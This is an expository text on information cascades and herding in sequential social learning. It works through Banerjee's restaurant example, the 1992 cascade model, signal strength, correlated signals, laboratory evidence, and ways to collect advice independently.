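The commander's check on his officers works only if they report separately, because an officer who had heard the others could pass it by repeating the majority's answer. Many advisers do hear one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on how people learn from others' choices, cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. Each refusal looks like an independent judgement of the kidney, but it may only repeat an earlier one.

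Two 1992 papers explained how this can happen among people who reason correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out 51% sure that A is better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. She goes to A. The second person infers her signal, which cancels his own, so he relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there too. He would have chosen A whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same problem. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

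The second person chose sensibly for himself, but his choice hid his signal from the other 98. Banerjee calls this harm to later people the "herd externality". If he had followed his own signal, the third person would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her.

### Cascades and herds

Most later work uses the model from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The state and the conditionally independent signals are the same as in the basic survey model, but each agent hears all the earlier recommendations, though not the signals behind them. She then recommends the state she thinks more likely given those recommendations and her own signal.

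An *information cascade* begins when the earlier recommendations are strong enough evidence that an agent would recommend the same thing whatever her own signal. In a *herd*, all agents from some point on recommend the same thing. In this model a cascade leads to a herd, because an agent in a cascade reveals nothing about her signal, so the next agent, whose signal is of the same quality, is in the same position. Ten yeses in a row may be the start of a herd, but an observer cannot tell from them whether the tenth agent would have said no if her signal had been no.

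### The cascade in the running example

Suppose the residents answer one after another, and each has a signal that is right 70% of the time. The first follows her signal. If the second resident's signal disagrees with the first's recommendation, the two cancel and state 1 has a probability of 1/2. Assume, as Banerjee does, that a resident in this position follows her own signal. The first two recommendations then reveal both signals.

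If the first two residents both say yes, the odds of state 1 are (7/3)² = 49/9, or 5.4 to 1. If the third resident's signal is no, she divides these odds by 7/3 and still gets 7 to 3 in favour of state 1, so she says yes anyway, as does everyone after her. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the third resident is in the same position as the first. The cascade therefore starts when one recommendation leads by two, which can only happen after an even number of residents.

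Two residents' signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so they agree with probability 0.58. No cascade has started after ten residents only if five pairs in a row disagree, which has probability 0.42⁵ = 0.013, so one has started with probability 0.987. A cascade is correct with probability 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. The eleventh resident is therefore right with probability 0.987 × 0.845 + 0.013 × 0.7, or about 84%.

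| Position in the sequence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the agent in that position | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.819 | 0.834 | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.845 |
| Majority of that many separate answers | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 | 0.922 | above 0.999 |

The rows are equal up to the third agent, who in effect follows the majority of the first three signals. After that, most signals are lost, and on average only about 3.4 signals influence anyone, however long the sequence is.

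The order of the signals can matter more than how many there are on each side. If the first two residents have yes signals and the other nine have no signals, all eleven say yes. If they had answered separately, they would have voted nine to two for no, which would make state 0 about 377 times as likely as state 1. A unanimous yes from ten residents in sequence gives odds of only 5.4 to 1 for state 1, the same as the first two yeses alone.

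The way agents break ties strongly affects how often a cascade is correct. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The second yes may therefore come from an agent with a no signal, so two yeses are weaker evidence, but they still start a cascade. The probability that the cascade is correct becomes p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), where p is the accuracy of a signal. With p = 0.7 this is 0.753, so observing others raises an agent's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 14 when tied agents follow their own signals.

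Agents with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, whose no is stronger evidence than their yes, can fall into a cascade on no even faster. If the first agent says no, the second says no even after a yes signal, because the odds of state 1 are then 2.25/6 = 0.375. The same holds for every later agent, so one no at the start is enough, whereas a cascade on yes needs at least three yeses. Late agents are right about 86% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the best rule applied to ten separate answers.

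### Why the official should follow the last agent

An official who hears the whole sequence can do no better than adopt the last recommendation, because the last agent has heard all the earlier recommendations and also has her own signal. Suppose she says yes. Given the earlier recommendations and any signal that would have led her to say yes, state 1 is at least as likely as state 0. The official does not know which of these signals she had, but state 1 is still at least as likely after averaging over them.

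The argument requires the agents to understand the information structure and want a correct answer, but their information need not be independent, and the official need not know how it is correlated. The last agent could always ignore the others and be right 70% of the time, so an official who follows her is right at least 70% of the time under every correlation. The random dictator rule gives the same guarantee when agents answer separately.

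The agents in a sequence are no longer symmetric, because later ones are more accurate. In the running example, following one of the eleven at random is right 80% of the time, 4 percentage points less often than following the last. If the reply slips carry no names, majority rule works as well as following the last agent. Once a cascade has started, the majority agrees with the last agent, and if none has started after ten answers, the eleventh breaks the tie. But the official should treat the majority as about 84% reliable whatever its size, since a lead of eleven contains no more evidence than a lead of two.

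### Signals of unbounded strength

A cascade occurs in the running example because no resident can have evidence stronger than 7 to 3. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied signals of any kind and found that the outcome depends on whether their strength has a limit. Signals are *bounded* if no single signal can move an agent's belief beyond some fixed level of certainty, and *unbounded* if a signal can, however rarely, bring that belief arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction.

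Two examples from the survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues show the difference. In both, a signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with higher numbers favouring state 1. In the first, the likelihood of s in state 1 divided by its likelihood in state 0 is 1/2 + s, which lies between 1/2 and 3/2. In the second, the ratio is s/(1 − s), which can take any positive value. Suppose that the prior is even and everyone so far has said yes. By Bayes' rule, each further yes in the first example changes the odds of state 1 from R to 3R/4 + 1/2, so their distance from 2 shrinks by a quarter each time. In the second, each further yes changes the odds from R to R + 2.

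| Odds of state 1 after a run of yeses | 0 yeses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (two-valued signals) | 1 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Bounded signals of varying strength | 1 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 1.94 | just below 2 |
| Unbounded signals | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 201 |

The middle row shows a herd without a cascade. An agent ignores her signal completely only if the odds are at least 2, and a run of yeses brings them close to 2 but never to it. After ten yeses in state 0, the next agent still says no 1.4% of the time. This probability falls so quickly that a wrong herd can last for ever. Smith and Sørensen call this outcome a *limit cascade*, in which learning slows towards zero but never stops.

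In the bottom row, a wrong herd cannot last. After ten yeses in state 0, the next agent says no about 9% of the time, and after n yeses the probability is roughly 1/(n + 1). These probabilities add up to infinity, so a dissenter eventually appears. In state 1 they fall much faster, roughly as 1/(4(n + 1)²), so a correct herd can last. Only someone with a very strong signal would contradict ten others, so one no after ten yeses moves the odds from 21 to 1 in favour of state 1 to about 2 to 1 against it, and the official should follow the dissenter.

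Smith and Sørensen's general result follows the same logic. Suppose that with unbounded signals the public belief settled at 90%. Every agent would still have some fixed chance of receiving a signal strong enough to overturn it, so each recommendation would still carry information. An endless series of informative recommendations would keep moving the belief, so it could not have settled. *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to many other ways of exchanging views, including those in which agents revise their choices repeatedly. If signals are unbounded and nearly everyone in a very large group ends up agreeing, they agree on the right answer.

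Learning can nevertheless be slow. Ten yeses in the unbounded example give odds of 21 to 1, but ten agents with the same signals who answered separately would give odds of 59,049 to 1. The condition also cannot be checked, because no amount of data can distinguish extremely strong but extremely rare signals from signals that never occur. The survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues therefore treats the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as a matter of modelling convenience. For an official with eleven residents, the distinction matters less than how often strong evidence turns up.

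Learning can fail in another way when agents have different preferences. Smith and Sørensen show that beliefs may then settle at a point where observing choices gives no new information about the state, even though agents continue to make different choices forever. This happens where a yes is equally likely in both states, for example because some agents want to match the state, others want to avoid it, and the two groups' reactions offset each other.

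### More than two states

With more than two states, learning can succeed even though signals are not unbounded. Suppose a share is undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3), and each investor observes the state's number plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A very low observation makes state 1 nearly certain and a very high one makes state 3 nearly certain, but no observation makes state 2 nearly certain. If the states are equally likely at first, the strongest evidence for state 2, an observation of exactly 2, raises its probability only from 33% to 45%.

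Whether this stops investors from learning depends on which actions are available to them. In an example from *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026), buying a share gains 1 if it is undervalued, because the price will recover, and also if it is overvalued, because investors can profit from the bubble while it lasts. Buying loses 1 if the share is fairly valued, and not buying yields 0. An investor would therefore refrain only if they thought the share was more than 50% likely to be fairly valued. If the three states are equally likely at the start, nobody ever refrains, so everybody buys and nobody learns anything from other investors' choices. If investors can also sell a small amount, which is the best choice for an overvalued share, learning succeeds from any prior that gives all three states a positive probability. Very high observations now lead to selling and very low ones to buying,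 so investors' choices help distinguish overvalued shares from undervalued ones.

*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a general condition for success. For any two actions, some signal must be able to make an agent almost sure that the first is better than the second, and another signal almost sure of the opposite. It is then enough that someone can always reject a wrong action, even if no agent can identify the right one alone. The epidemic in which illness may be falling, rising slowly or rising fast meets this condition if residents' evidence is normally distributed around the truth. No resident could be nearly certain that illness is rising slowly, but some could be nearly certain that it is rising, which is all that the choice of measures requires.

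Chen also found that whether learning succeeds can depend on the prior. With two states and finitely many actions, learning succeeds either from every prior that rules out no state or from none. Kartik and colleagues had conjectured a property that would have extended this result to more states when there are two actions. Chen's counterexample has three states and two actions, with the first action best in states 1 and 3 and the second best in state 2. If the prior probabilities are 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14 and agents keep choosing the first action, beliefs approach 1/3 for each state. The first action is then best whatever signal an agent receives, so the group can remain wrong forever when the state is 2. If the prior is 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the same choices lead towards certainty that the state is 1, and no wrong herd can last. Outside the set of priors at which agents ignore their signals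 from the start, learning succeeds from almost every prior. The failures require a coincidence, such as states 1 and 3 being exactly equally likely.

### When each agent's evidence resembles the last one's

So far the residents' signals have been conditionally independent. In *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, Awaya and Krishna (2026) let each signal depend on the one before it, as when today's investors and yesterday's both respond to the same announcement. The signals follow a Markov process, so the next signal depends on the past only through the current one.

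With probability r, an agent gets the same signal as her predecessor because the two share a source. Otherwise she gets a fresh signal, drawn the same way as the first agent's. Every agent's signal therefore has the same accuracy, and r measures how persistent the signals are. In the main example, the accuracy is 70% and the prior is 0.6.

A signal that differs from the previous one must be fresh, so it multiplies the odds of state 1 by 7/3 if it is a yes, or divides them by 7/3 if it is a no. A signal that repeats the previous one may just be a copy of it, so it is weaker evidence. With r = 0.5, a yes after a yes has probability 0.85 in state 1 and 0.65 in state 0, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

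Awaya and Krishna prove that a herd always forms and is sometimes wrong. With a prior of 0.6, a yes from the first agent starts a cascade at once. A first no does not, and whether a later agent ignores a yes signal depends on how many noes in a row came before her. The prior odds are 1.5. The first no and her own yes signal cancel because both carry full weight. Each further no multiplies the odds by a factor γ, which is 3/7 if signals are independent and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. After k noes, an agent with a yes signal therefore faces odds of 1.5 × γᵏ⁻¹, and she ignores her signal if these odds are below 1.

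Greater persistence can make wrong herds less likely as well as more likely, even though it leaves the agents with less information between them. The table, calculated from Awaya and Krishna's formula, shows both effects.

| Probability of repeating the previous signal (r) | Opening noes that start a herd | Probability of a wrong herd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 22.0% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 24.6% |
| 0.33 | 2 | 25.1% |
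| 0.34 | 3 | 22.4% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 24.7% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 25.5% |
| 1 | everyone has the first agent's signal | 30.0% |

Greater persistence has two opposing effects on the probability of a wrong herd. As long as the number of noes needed to start a herd stays the same, those noes contain less information, so the herd is wrong more often. But greater persistence also makes agents slower to give up their own signals. At r = 0.33, an agent with a yes signal who has heard two noes faces odds of 0.997 and says no. At r = 0.34, the odds are 1.006, so she says yes and her successors learn from it, which lowers the probability of a wrong herd by nearly 3 percentage points. A similar threshold applies to yeses that follow an opening no. There are infinitely many such drops as r approaches 1, so the probability rises and falls repeatedly.

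In this example, independent signals are better than any of the persistent ones in the table, but Awaya and Krishna prove that a little persistence is better than none if the prior is nearly as strong as a signal. With a prior of 0.69 and signals that are right 70% of the time, raising r from 0 to 0.026 lowers the probability of a wrong herd from 19.6% to 16.3%, because the third agent no longer ignores its own signal after two opening noes.

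Persistence can make rational behaviour look irrational. With r = 0.9, an agent who has heard ten noes and has a yes signal should still say yes, since the ten noes may come from one or two sources. An observer who assumed independent signals would think she was a contrarian. At each threshold, a small rise in persistence makes neighbouring agents disagree more often, because they rely on their own signals for longer.

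These results assume that the agents know r and account for it. Agents who neglected correlation, like many participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, would join the herd after two noes at every level of persistence, so their error would rise with persistence without the drops.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Each participant privately saw one draw from an urn they could not identify, and the draw indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. Participants then announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 periods in which the early draws were unbalanced enough to make following earlier guesses rational. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for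 conforming to others' reports. They observed substantial cascades in that version too.

A person who copies others may still be using her own evidence. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) collected participants' beliefs as well as their choices, and used signals that varied continuously in strength. The beliefs show whether a different signal would have changed a person's choice. If none would have, the person is in a cascade, not just a herd.

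Later evidence suggests that people give their own information far too much weight and follow others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments on the 1992 model and used participants' actual behaviour to work out the best choice in each situation. Where the best choice was to follow others against one's own signal, participants earned on average 53% of the possible payoffs, hardly more than they would have by choosing at random.

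This mistake hurts the people who make it but helps those who come after them. A resident who says no after two yeses because she trusts her own signal reveals evidence that a perfectly rational resident would have hidden. The survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues makes the same point about overconfident agents. If all eleven residents followed their own signals, majority rule would be right 92% of the time and the last resident only 70%, so the official should not follow the last resident. The best rule for a sequence therefore depends on how the agents treat one another's advice.

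### Collecting advice before agents confer

The simplest remedy is to keep the agents apart until they have answered. Banerjee suggests preventing the first n people from seeing anyone else's choice, then letting the rest choose in turn after seeing what those n people chose. Suppose that 100 people each need to make the right choice, with signals as in the running example. If they all choose in sequence, about 84 of them are right on average. If the first eleven choose separately, those eleven are right only 70% of the time, but the other 89 can follow a majority that is right 92% of the time, so about 90 people are right on average. Choosing separately makes the eleven less accurate on average but benefits the others. An official who only wants advice does not need each resident to be right, and so should collect all the answers separately.

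When people can't answer separately, as in a committee that meets around a table, the order of speaking matters. Suppose one resident is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. If she speaks first, everyone else defers to her even when their own signals disagree, so the whole group is right only 71% of the time. If she speaks second, those who speak late are right about 81% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch therefore suggest that it may be best for the least reliable people to decide first. According to the later survey, judges of the Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including those of the US Navy, still vote in a similar order.

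Public information can also help or hurt. A public test that is right 71% of the time, announced before anyone speaks, starts a cascade immediately and leaves everyone 71% accurate. The same test helps if it comes after a cascade has started, because by then the recommendations no longer reveal anything new. Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. If two yes signals started a cascade that has reached a thousand yeses, one public no signal as reliable as a single resident's evidence is enough to make the next resident follow her own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the effect of public information for 1,000 agents whose signals are right 75% of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public information, 86% with an average of one public release at a random point in the sequence, and 98% with ten.

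Finer answers can also delay a cascade, but only if the choices are fine enough. In the survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, agents choose a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the state, so each picks the available number closest to her probability of state 1. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time. With three choices (0, 1/2 and 1), the first agent's probability is 0.3 or 0.7, and 1/2 is the closest number to both. She chooses it whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her, so adding a "don't know" option to a yes-or-no question means that no one's choice reveals her signal. With five choices (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1), agents reveal their signals until one side leads by four, and the cascade is correct 96.7% of the time. With a yes-or-no choice, the cascade starts at a lead of two and is correct 84.5% of the time.

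Agents who care only about whether the official's final guess is right could solve the problem without any of these devices. Each would report her own signal and ignore what she has heard, even when she believes the opposite, because the official learns more from her signal than from her conclusion. An official can encourage this by asking residents what they have seen in their own circles, which a neighbour's answer cannot change, and then drawing the conclusion.
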